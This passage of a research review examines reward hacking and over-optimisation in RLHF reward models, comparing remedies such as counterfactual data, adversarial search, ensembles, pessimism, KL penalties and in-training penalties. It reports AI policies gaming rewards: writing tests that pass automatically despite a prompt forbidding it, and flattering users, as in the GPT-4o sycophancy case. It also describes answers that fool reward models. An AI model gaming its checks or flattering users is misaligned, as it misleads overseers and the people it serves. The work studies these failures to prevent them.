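2. It rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of these causes, changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the "preferred" label.
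3. Pairs of old and new answers reappear under an unrelated question, labelled as ties.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and only those on which it is wrong or unsure go into the training data.

The third step deals with changes that come along with an improvement. If making an answer clearer also makes it longer, a reward model could learn to reward the extra length. Under an unrelated question, the clearer answer is no better than the other one, but it is still longer. For a tie with an estimated gap g, the loss is

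−½[ln σ(g) + ln σ(−g)]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 when they differ by three points in either direction.

A 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly reached 81.2% accuracy on RewardBench after ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. For models that score each answer separately, the figures were 79.1%, 83.5% and 85.5%. Crome also did better on 21 of the 23 kinds of altered input in reWordBench, though its training had not included those alterations. Part of the gain could come from the knowledge of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that wrote the pairs. But Crome still beat RRM on RewardBench, by 85.2% to 82.5%, when a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote them.

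The evidence on optimisation is mixed. Against best-of-n sampling with an ordinary reward model, Crome won 28.1% of comparisons and lost 13.9% at n = 4, and won 44.8% and lost 21.9% at n = 32. Crome won about 67% of the decided comparisons at both values of n, so the wider margin at n = 32 comes from fewer ties rather than growing resistance to reward hacking. On a safety test, however, its advantage grew with n, as harmful answers got through less often while refusals of harmless requests stayed at a similar rate.

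Srivastava and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model, that the error in the learned weights grows with the number of true causes but only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. Even thousands of irrelevant properties would therefore add little error. The proof assumes that changing a cause of quality does not change the spurious features, but the need for tied pairs shows that real rewrites often break this assumption.

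### Searching for answers that the reward model overrates

The experiment that followed over-optimisation most directly is by Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They train a second policy whose only purpose is to find answers that a reward model overrates:

1. The search policy earns reward for answers that the target reward model scores above the ordinary policy's average and that another reward model scores very low.
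2. A filter keeps the answers on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers.
3. Each remaining answer becomes the rejected half of a pair. The preferred half is an ordinary answer with an above-average score.
4. About 1,000 of these pairs join the original data, and the researchers train a new reward model from scratch.

After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. The labels rely on disagreement between reward models instead of annotators, which is risky because disagreement does not always mean that an answer is bad. A check with a gold model supports this method for extreme cases. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.70 for answers from the search policy, but only −0.05 for ordinary answers.

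The search exposed flaws in three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the overrated answer was worse in 79% to 100% of sampled pairs, depending on the model.

Bukharin and colleagues then trained policies against the repaired reward models. In a set-up like Gao, Schulman and Hilton's, the highest gold reward was only slightly better than with the usual method, but it fell much less as training continued. When they used human preference data and had language models judge the results, policies stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. Training was also more stable than with RRM, and developers could combine the two methods. Accuracy on RewardBench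 barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so developers relying on that benchmark would have missed the improvement.

Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect the reward model overfitted to the overrated answers because they were too similar. Even data collected to expose a reward model's mistakes can therefore be too narrow.

### Fine-tuning compared with editing the model

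*BiasReducer* (2026) divides remedies for biased reward models into those that change training and those that edit a finished model. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a new benchmark, RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of a sound answer and a flawed one, covering 13 kinds of flaw. Most pairs concern law, policy and compliance. In these, the flawed answer keeps the length and structure of the sound one but might cite an invented court case, leave out part of a legal test or drop a necessary caveat.

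Eight reward models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs. The rate varied greatly with the type of flaw. One model scored the sound answer higher in only 21.4% of pairs where the flawed answer had lost its caveats. The two answers in these pairs are nearly equal in length, so correcting for length would help little.

HARVE edits the last step of a reward model, which multiplies the numbers in the network's final hidden state by a list of weights and adds up the results. For each of the three or four flaws that a model handles worst, the method collects the pairs in which the flawed answer scored higher. It averages the difference in hidden state between the flawed and sound answers, then subtracts the part of the weights that points in those directions. The researchers subtracted between 1.1 and 2.5 times that part, so the edited models gave such differences a negative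 weight.

HARVE raised the share of pairs scored correctly by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the flaws chosen for editing, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. On the other flaws, fine-tuning gained about 2 points and HARVE about 1, though the fine-tuning data included some of these flaws.

This was a weak version of fine-tuning because it used only 157 pairs with flawed answers, mixed with three or five times as many ordinary pairs, and froze the weights that HARVE edits. The result favours editing when examples are scarce, but it is poor evidence that adding data cannot work. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automatically found six candidate biases from 50 pairs and fine-tuned reward models on data built around them. Scores on RewardHackBench improved for all three models tested.

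The HARVE study did not optimise any policy against the edited models, so the effect of the edits on over-optimisation is unknown. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also repairs reward models internally. It attributes contradictory scores for equivalent answers to brittle internal features, suppresses those features without retraining, and argues that more data or larger models may not remove them.

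### Features that nobody thought to vary

With this approach, designers can vary only the features they think of. RRM and Crome partly avoid this limitation because neither needs a list of spurious features. But Crome does need a list of what makes an answer good, and it creates no pairs specifically for a quality missing from that list.

Correcting the features on a list can also shift optimisation to features that aren't on it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing a reward model's length bias redirects optimisation to correlated features, most likely flattery and a confident tone. Suppose a reward model gives equal weight to quality, length and confidence, which are independent and normally distributed across the starting policy's answers. A policy optimised to a KL divergence of 6 then raises each by 2 standard deviations. If the developer removes the weight on length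 and optimises to the same KL divergence, quality and confidence each rise by 2.4 standard deviations. The correction can also discard useful information. The paper cites experiments in which two ways of reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

Defenders can reply that a search can find features the designer did not think of. Probably no one would have listed missing punctuation among the things a leading reward model might reward. Automated searches of the data can also help. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for simple properties that predict which answer is labeled "preferred", and it rediscovered length and formatting biases in a newer version of RewardBench without being told to look for them. On one part of the benchmark, none of its 95 candidate features was significant, which could mean that the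 data had no such shortcut or that the search had no way of describing it.

Like Anthropic's test with a split dataset, Bukharin and colleagues' search misses errors that both reward models share. The search stopped finding errors after two rounds, but errors it could not find may remain. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can still score meaningless text above good reference answers.

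The reply therefore justifies searching for weaknesses, but not trusting a reward model when a search finds none. The search must also be repeated for each new reward model, because weaknesses found in one model carried over only weakly, or not at all, to the others. Bukharin and colleagues used 672 GPU-hours with two rounds, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

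## The case for limiting optimisation because no dataset covers enough

Some researchers expect a reward model to have gaps whatever data developers collect and however hard they search for weaknesses, because a language model can write far more kinds of answer than anyone can label. Fluri and colleagues proved that in some settings no data distribution is safe. On this view, good data still help, but the main safeguard is to limit how hard the policy optimises the score and to monitor its answers during optimisation. Nie and colleagues set a simple limit by capping the predicted win rate. Other methods lower the score wherever it is likely to be wrong, so that optimisation favours those answers less.

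### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five models on identical data. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training pairs. Their scores should be similar where labels are plentiful but tend to differ where labels are scarce, because chance has more influence there. Disagreement can therefore serve as a warning that labels are scarce.

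Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a constant times the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean

Averaging the reward models' scores offers limited protection, because one model's large overestimate can pull up the mean. The lowest score does not overrate an answer as long as at least one model does not overrate it.

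Suppose three models score a correct answer and two wrong ones.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, in an unusual style | 5 | 4 | −3 | 2.0 | −3.0 | −4.3 |
| Wrong, long and confident | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

No labelled pair resembles the answer in the unusual style, and the models extrapolate differently. The mean still ranks it above the correct answer, but the other two rules rank it far below. The long, confident answer is also unlike anything in the data, but all three models have learned that longer answers are better. They agree almost perfectly, so every rule scores this wrong answer about two points above the correct one.

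The variance rule gives the unusual answer −4.3, which is lower than any of the three models' scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain this by deriving all three rules from one formula,

−λ ln(average of e^(−r/λ))

where the average is over the models' scores r, and λ is the weight of the KL penalty. With a very large λ the formula gives the mean, and with a very small one it gives the lowest score. A developer who optimises harder should therefore also be more cautious. The variance rule, with a constant of 1/(2λ), is exact only if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution. For the unusual answer with λ = 1, the full formula gives −1.9. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because five models are too few to show the shape of the distribution.

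### How much ensembles help

Coste and colleagues used a set-up like Gao, Schulman and Hilton's, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the lowest-score and variance rules showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over single reward models with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

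Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. Cautious scoring therefore let the policy move further before its answers got worse. Using four or five models gave most of the benefit.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But two reward models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

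Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. On a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling with such an ensemble beat the starting policy in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% when the members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. These figures may be too high because the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences.

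Combining scores also requires a common zero point. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't fix one, so each reward model may have a different zero point for each prompt, which would make the lowest score meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that kept the two scores in each training pair centred near zero.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues show real cases of both kinds of wrong answer in the worked example. In one, a single reward model scored an off-topic reply above average, and the ensemble reduced the error. In the other, every model in the ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question.

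Optimisation against an ensemble of reward models made their shared errors common. In a chatbot task, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the training data, but about half of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid contradicting the source.

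Ensembles show uncertainty well when two options are nearly equal, but they often underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extend the same trend. This is a serious limitation because optimisation moves the policy towards answers far from that data.

Adding more models to an ensemble would not remove the errors they share. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble using the mean grows, its policy approaches the optimal policy for the average reward model. Suppose each model overrates an answer by 3 points, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to about 0.9, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.2, but the ensemble still overrates the answer by 3 points on average.

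Ensembles also need a lot of computation, because every member has to score every answer. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, such as several scoring layers on one shared network or a single model whose weights are the average of several models' weights. Sharing more of the network saves computation but probably loses some of the diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found useful. *RewardUQ* (2026) still describes ensembles as the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead trains a single model to give a calibrated range for each score. Guarantees for such ranges usually hold only when new answers resemble those used for calibration, and optimisation tends to produce answers that don't.

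### Pessimistic reward models

A reward model can also be pessimistic without an ensemble. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it with a method called PET. Each step works as follows:

1. A language model writes 64 answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.
2. Training lowers that answer's score relative to an answer from a reference policy.
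3. The same update also trains the reward model on the human preference pairs, so that it keeps predicting them.

Under PET, an answer can keep a high score only if lowering that score would contradict the labels. High scores that come from extrapolation fall because no labels support them. Unlike Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial training, PET lowers the highest score without checking whether the answer is bad.

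Xu and colleagues tested the method on summarisation with models of about 1 billion parameters. The table gives the KL divergence from the reference policy and the win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by a larger language model.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
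| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a very bad policy and the pessimistic one did not. This is strong evidence that PET removed most of the errors the policy would otherwise have exploited. The pessimistic model also remained reliable under far more optimisation than the best-of-64 sampling used in its fine-tuning, which has a KL divergence of only about 3.2. However, the best result with PET was only 0.6 points above the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, so on this task pessimism replaced the penalty but hardly improved on it.

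The result also shows that KL divergence is a crude measure of danger. The policy with a divergence of 114 wrote summaries about as good as those of the policy at 9.2, so a limit on KL would have ruled out a harmless policy.

PET still depends on coverage. Xu and colleagues proved that, given enough labels, its best-of-n policy does nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. If the data cover no good policy, the theorem does not guarantee a good one. The proof also assumes that some setting of the reward model's weights reproduces the true reward exactly.

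### What a KL penalty can do about extreme errors

A KL penalty applies to every change in the policy's probabilities, regardless of which answers the reward model misjudges. It works only if it outweighs the reward gained from those errors. Whether it does depends on how rare very large errors are.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as true reward plus error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. If the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero. If true reward is light-tailed, those policies have hardly any more true reward than the starting one. The researchers call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart,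 after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The policies in their proof give extremely overrated answers very rarely. Suppose the starting policy's answers exceed a proxy score of t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. A new policy gives such answers with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves as before. Each of these answers adds more than t to the total, so the average score rises by more than 1 whatever t is. The table compares the KL divergence for this heavy tail with the KL divergence for a light tail, where the starting probability is e^(−t) and the average score rises by about 1.

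| Score t | New share of answers above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with less and less KL divergence by giving rarer and more extreme answers, while 99.9% of its answers stay unchanged. With the light tail, extreme answers are already so rare that making them more common takes almost a full unit of KL divergence.

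Over-optimisation does not occur when the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit. Under these conditions, weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models by examining scores for random text and for a chatbot's answers, and by searching for sequences with extreme scores. The scores appeared light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. The best sequence the search found scored only about 1.9 points above the chatbot's average and was extremely unlikely. Giving it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02. They could not search all possible text, so some reward models may still have undetected heavy tails.

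Light tails do not make a reward model safe, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton still observed over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality. Even a reward model that is right on average at every level of quality can be over-optimised. In one of their examples, large errors occur only among answers of middling quality. The answers with the highest proxy scores are then nearly always middling ones with large errors, so stricter selection stops finding better answers.

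Later work examines the strength and form of the penalty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed that the damage from scoring errors can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens. A very strong penalty also has drawbacks because, according to *ARMOR* (2026), it penalises all changes to the policy equally, good or bad. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) deliberately made proxy rewards heavy-tailed. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. Under penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can give more weight to large increases in probability, the gold reward followed the proxy reward more closely.

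Developers can also limit the score directly. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends a bounded reward that grows quickly at first and then levels off, so that an enormous score earns little more reward than a good one. A bounded reward cannot have heavy tails, but the bound is a drawback when the extremes are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

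### Watching for bad habits during training

Ensembles, pessimism and KL penalties all work without anyone reading the policy's answers. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, have a language model read them while training continues. Their method, Dynalize, repeats the following cycle:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 prompts. It sees each answer's score and whether it was above or below the average for its prompt.
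2. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and describes them as penalties that can be checked on a single answer. It must find examples under at least two prompts.
3. A second pass discards duplicates, and at most one new penalty joins the active list.
4. A smaller language model checks every new answer against the list. Each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward model's score.
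5. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

The researchers tested Dynalize on counselling and creative writing, where no program can check quality. They trained the policy, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, for 200 steps. The counselling reward model learned from psychologists' preferences between replies, and the creative-writing reward model learned from readers' preferences between stories. Language models rated quality on two benchmarks. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

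| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, quality rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. With Dynalize, quality peaked higher on both tasks and fell less afterwards.

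The habits Dynalize suppressed were often harmless in a single answer but absurd when repeated across thousands. Under ordinary training, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Under Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty covered that opening. In creative writing, almost all of the ordinary policy's stories eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

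Other faults were more serious. When one client told the counsellor about having ice cream with his wife after her dental appointment, the ordinary policy asked, "What was she like on that first date?" The Dynalize policy asked whether they had gone somewhere special. By the end of training, more than 90% of the ordinary policy's counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits that Dynalize had found. Its replies averaged more than four of these habits each, compared with fewer than two for the Dynalize policy.

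The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and rated the results, which could have favoured Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same counselling conversations, and both found an advantage at least as large. Averaged over the last quarter of training, Dynalize was 1.14 points ahead on whether replies sounded natural and not formulaic, but only 0.19 to 0.35 points ahead on the other four criteria, such as clinical accuracy and ethical conduct. One would expect the largest gain in style, because most penalties concerned it. Human ratings would be needed to show how much clients or readers benefit.

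Dynalize can act only after a bad habit has appeared in several answers, and only if the language model checking them flags it. It could miss an invented fact that sounds plausible. Checking every answer also adds computation.

### Retraining the reward model on known exploits

A list of exploits, with examples of each, would help a developer improve the training data. Baldo and colleagues used theirs to test whether better data could make the penalties unnecessary.

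The researchers built new pairs from counselling replies that the policy had written during training. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored above the 75th percentile on the old reward model. The rejected reply answered the same prompt and triggered at least one penalty. They added these roughly 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model on the combined set. It was 78.61% accurate on the test set, compared with 78.48% for the old one.

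They then trained a policy against the new reward model. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. Running Dynalize with the new reward model produced 15 penalties, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first 20. They conclude that a policy is likely to find other exploits even after developers correct specific biases.

The lists overlap more than that description suggests. At least six of the 15 penalties describe habits from the first list. Two are for asking several questions at once, two for repeating the client's words before a question, one for offering a menu of options, and one for explaining at length why a topic such as sleep matters. More likely, the new data did not fully correct the reward model for these habits.

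Other penalties do look new, including one for replies so short that they seem dismissive, such as "Night." Most of the original penalties were for some kind of padding, so the preferred replies in the new pairs were probably shorter on average than the rejected ones. The reward model may have learned from this that short replies are good. If so, the corrective data introduced a new spurious feature, as the coverage and causal views would predict for pairs that differ mostly in one way.

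The choice of pairs also weakened the test. Preferred replies had to score highly on the old reward model, so the new data could not correct its scores for good replies that it had scored too low. Many pairs may also have added little, because the old model already ordered them correctly. If the penalised replies had been spread evenly over the old model's scores, it would have ordered about 87.5% of the pairs correctly. The true share was probably lower, since the penalised habits tended to raise scores. Srivastava and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or uncertain.

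The labels were also limited because no psychologist compared the new replies. A reply was labelled better partly because a language model found none of the listed habits in it, but it could still have had an unlisted fault.

The almost unchanged accuracy is weak evidence about whether retraining worked, because Bukharin and colleagues' repaired reward models also barely gained accuracy but were much more robust to optimisation. It would be more useful to measure how often the new reward model scored penalised replies above clean ones.

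The experiment is therefore good evidence that one round of new pairs, even half as many as the original dataset contained, can leave a reward model open to hacking. It is weak evidence that data can never solve the problem, because it covers one round in one domain, and the old reward model helped choose the pairs. Several rounds with fresh human labels would be more informative. If each round delayed the point in training at which quality began to fall, the new data would be closing gaps in coverage. If quality still began to fall at about the same point each time, and new forms of hacking replaced the old ones, a limit on optimisation would be hard to avoid.

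Developers can combine the two remedies. With the retrained reward model, Baldo and colleagues again got higher MindEval scores by adding Dynalize than by training on the reward model alone.

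## How much is due to missing data and how much to misleading labels

Baldo and colleagues' retraining test left open whether better data could end reward hacking, partly because no psychologist judged the new pairs. More labels help only if they record what the developer wants. Three faults can each make a policy score high and perform badly:

- Missing labels: the policy gives answers unlike any in the labelled pairs, so the reward model's scores for them are guesses.
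- Misleading labels: the pairs cover the right kinds of answer, but annotators' choices record approval instead of quality. For example, annotators may prefer a flattering answer to a correct one.
- Spillover: a score works well enough in one setting but shapes answers in others. Developers may apply it there, or the policy may carry over habits it has learned.

A developer can often distinguish missing labels, misleading labels and spillover by showing people the policy's answers. If the original annotators dislike the answers, labels were missing. If the annotators like them but experts who check them carefully do not, the labels are misleading. If an answer suits the original setting but people find it out of place where it now appears, the cause is spillover.

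| Fault | Remedy | What does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing labels | Label the policy's new answers, or vary the pairs more | More labels on the old kinds of answer |
| Misleading labels | Better-informed judges, or a penalty on what annotators overrate | More labels from the same annotators |
| Spillover | Limit where the score counts, and hold behaviour steady elsewhere | More labels from the original setting |

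People disliked the over-optimised Reddit summaries that ended in "pls halp", so missing labels probably explain that failure. Much of the other evidence also suggests missing labels, but partly because experiments like Gao, Schulman and Hilton's use labels that are correct by construction. Those experiments can't show how often misleading labels cause over-optimisation.

### Misleading labels with unlimited data

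Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, instead assume that no labels are missing. Their reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and reproduces annotators' preferences as well as its formula allows. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief.

Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with the user. Optimisation changes that share by

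p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/λ) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. If the starting policy never agrees with the false belief, p is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

Suppose the policy agrees 20% of the time before optimisation, and annotators choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time. The reward gap that fits those choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. After optimisation, the policy agrees 27% of the time at λ = 1, 65% at λ = 0.2 and 94% at λ = 0.1. A million more labels from the same annotators would only make the estimate of the reward gap more precise.

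Including comparisons in which annotators clearly reject blatant flattery hardly changes this. Suppose a tenth of the agreeing answers are so fawning that annotators choose the correction 99% of the time. Agreeing answers then score slightly lower on average than correcting ones, but at λ = 0.1 the policy still agrees 93% of the time, because training removes the fawning answers and keeps the subtler ones.

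To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. They had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Increasing n in best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. The scores show a bias but don't identify its cause. Annotators may have preferred agreement, or the reward models may have seen too few corrections of false beliefs.

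Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person may share the mistake. They have not tested this. The same person often does both, as with the annotators for *Llama 2* and the crowdworkers who talked to Anthropic's models.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops such agreement from becoming more common, which is 0.41 in the first example above. This remedy requires a program that recognises agreement reliably, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's errors too.

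### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April it was clear something was wrong, and the company began restoring the previous version the next day.

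The update combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. A made-up example shows how such changes can still cause harm together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. The honest answer ranks first as long as feedback has less than a third of the total weight. If feedback starts with 20% of the weight and two changes would each add 10 percentage points, either change alone keeps the honest answer ahead, but both together put the flattering answer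 ahead.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests missed the problem partly because they included no evaluation for sycophancy. Its other offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Those user trials measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they largely repeated the kind of judgement that had gone into the new reward. A bias towards agreement would raise both the trial results and the reward. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

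This is mainly a case of misleading labels. Thumbs ratings come from real conversations, so the data covered what people ask, and users apparently approved of the answers. The person rating an answer also wrote the prompt, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect increases the bias.

The diagnosis is still uncertain. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and does not report a training run with only the thumbs reward removed. It also says that user memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Missing data may also have contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one reply, so collecting more of them would not show whether people were glad of the advice a month later.

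OpenAI's other remedies were mostly about testing. It added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. These changes would catch misleading labels only if the people running the evaluations judge answers differently from the users who rated them.

### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why the company's models had begun to use goblins and gremlins so often in metaphors. It dates the first clear signs to the launch of GPT-5.1, after which use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. By GPT-5.4, OpenAI had found that the words were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins, on average, about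 78 times as often as other responses did.

The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same task without them.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of goblins became more common under those instructions, they also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. The policy carried the habit into settings where this reward did not apply. The company says a rewarded habit can also spread when developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. OpenAI's fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

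OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Removing a faulty reward is therefore not enough if its effects are already in the data.

OpenAI does not say how it built the Nerdy reward or who supplied the labels, so the reason the reward favoured goblins is unknown. Judges may have liked the goblins, in which case the labels were misleading. Or the labels may have been reasonable for single answers, where a goblin can be charming, but no comparison showed how goblins read when they appear constantly. That would be a case of missing data. Dynalize found similar habits, such as stories that always contained the word "galactic".

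In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the spread in two open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to say "goblin" under one system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) and measured how often they said it under others. The habit spread furthest when the training prompt was close to the model's default behaviour. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the smaller model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others.

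Zhao and colleagues then added a KL penalty that applied only when the model had no system prompt, to preserve its default behaviour. With the penalty, goblins appeared in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt but only 4.5% under the other prompts. This method reduces spillover directly and needs no new preference labels.

The experiment taught the habit through examples, whereas OpenAI's model learned it from a reward, so the two cases may differ. With a playful system prompt, the habit stayed mostly confined even without the penalty. This fits OpenAI's figures better than it may seem to, because a habit can grow by the same proportion everywhere and still be dozens of times more common where it began.

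### Reward hacking without preference data

Reward hacking can occur even when the reward uses no human preferences, which suggests that narrow preference data is not its main cause. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on programming problems with a faulty grader, which accepted any test function the model wrote as long as it ran without an error. The model learned to write tests that passed automatically, and did so in 42–55% of answers, including 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade it.

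Rubrics, the weighted checklists that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used to score excellent answers, have similar problems. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions and used the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini to check each criterion. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 other medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini supplied the proxy score, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the gold score.

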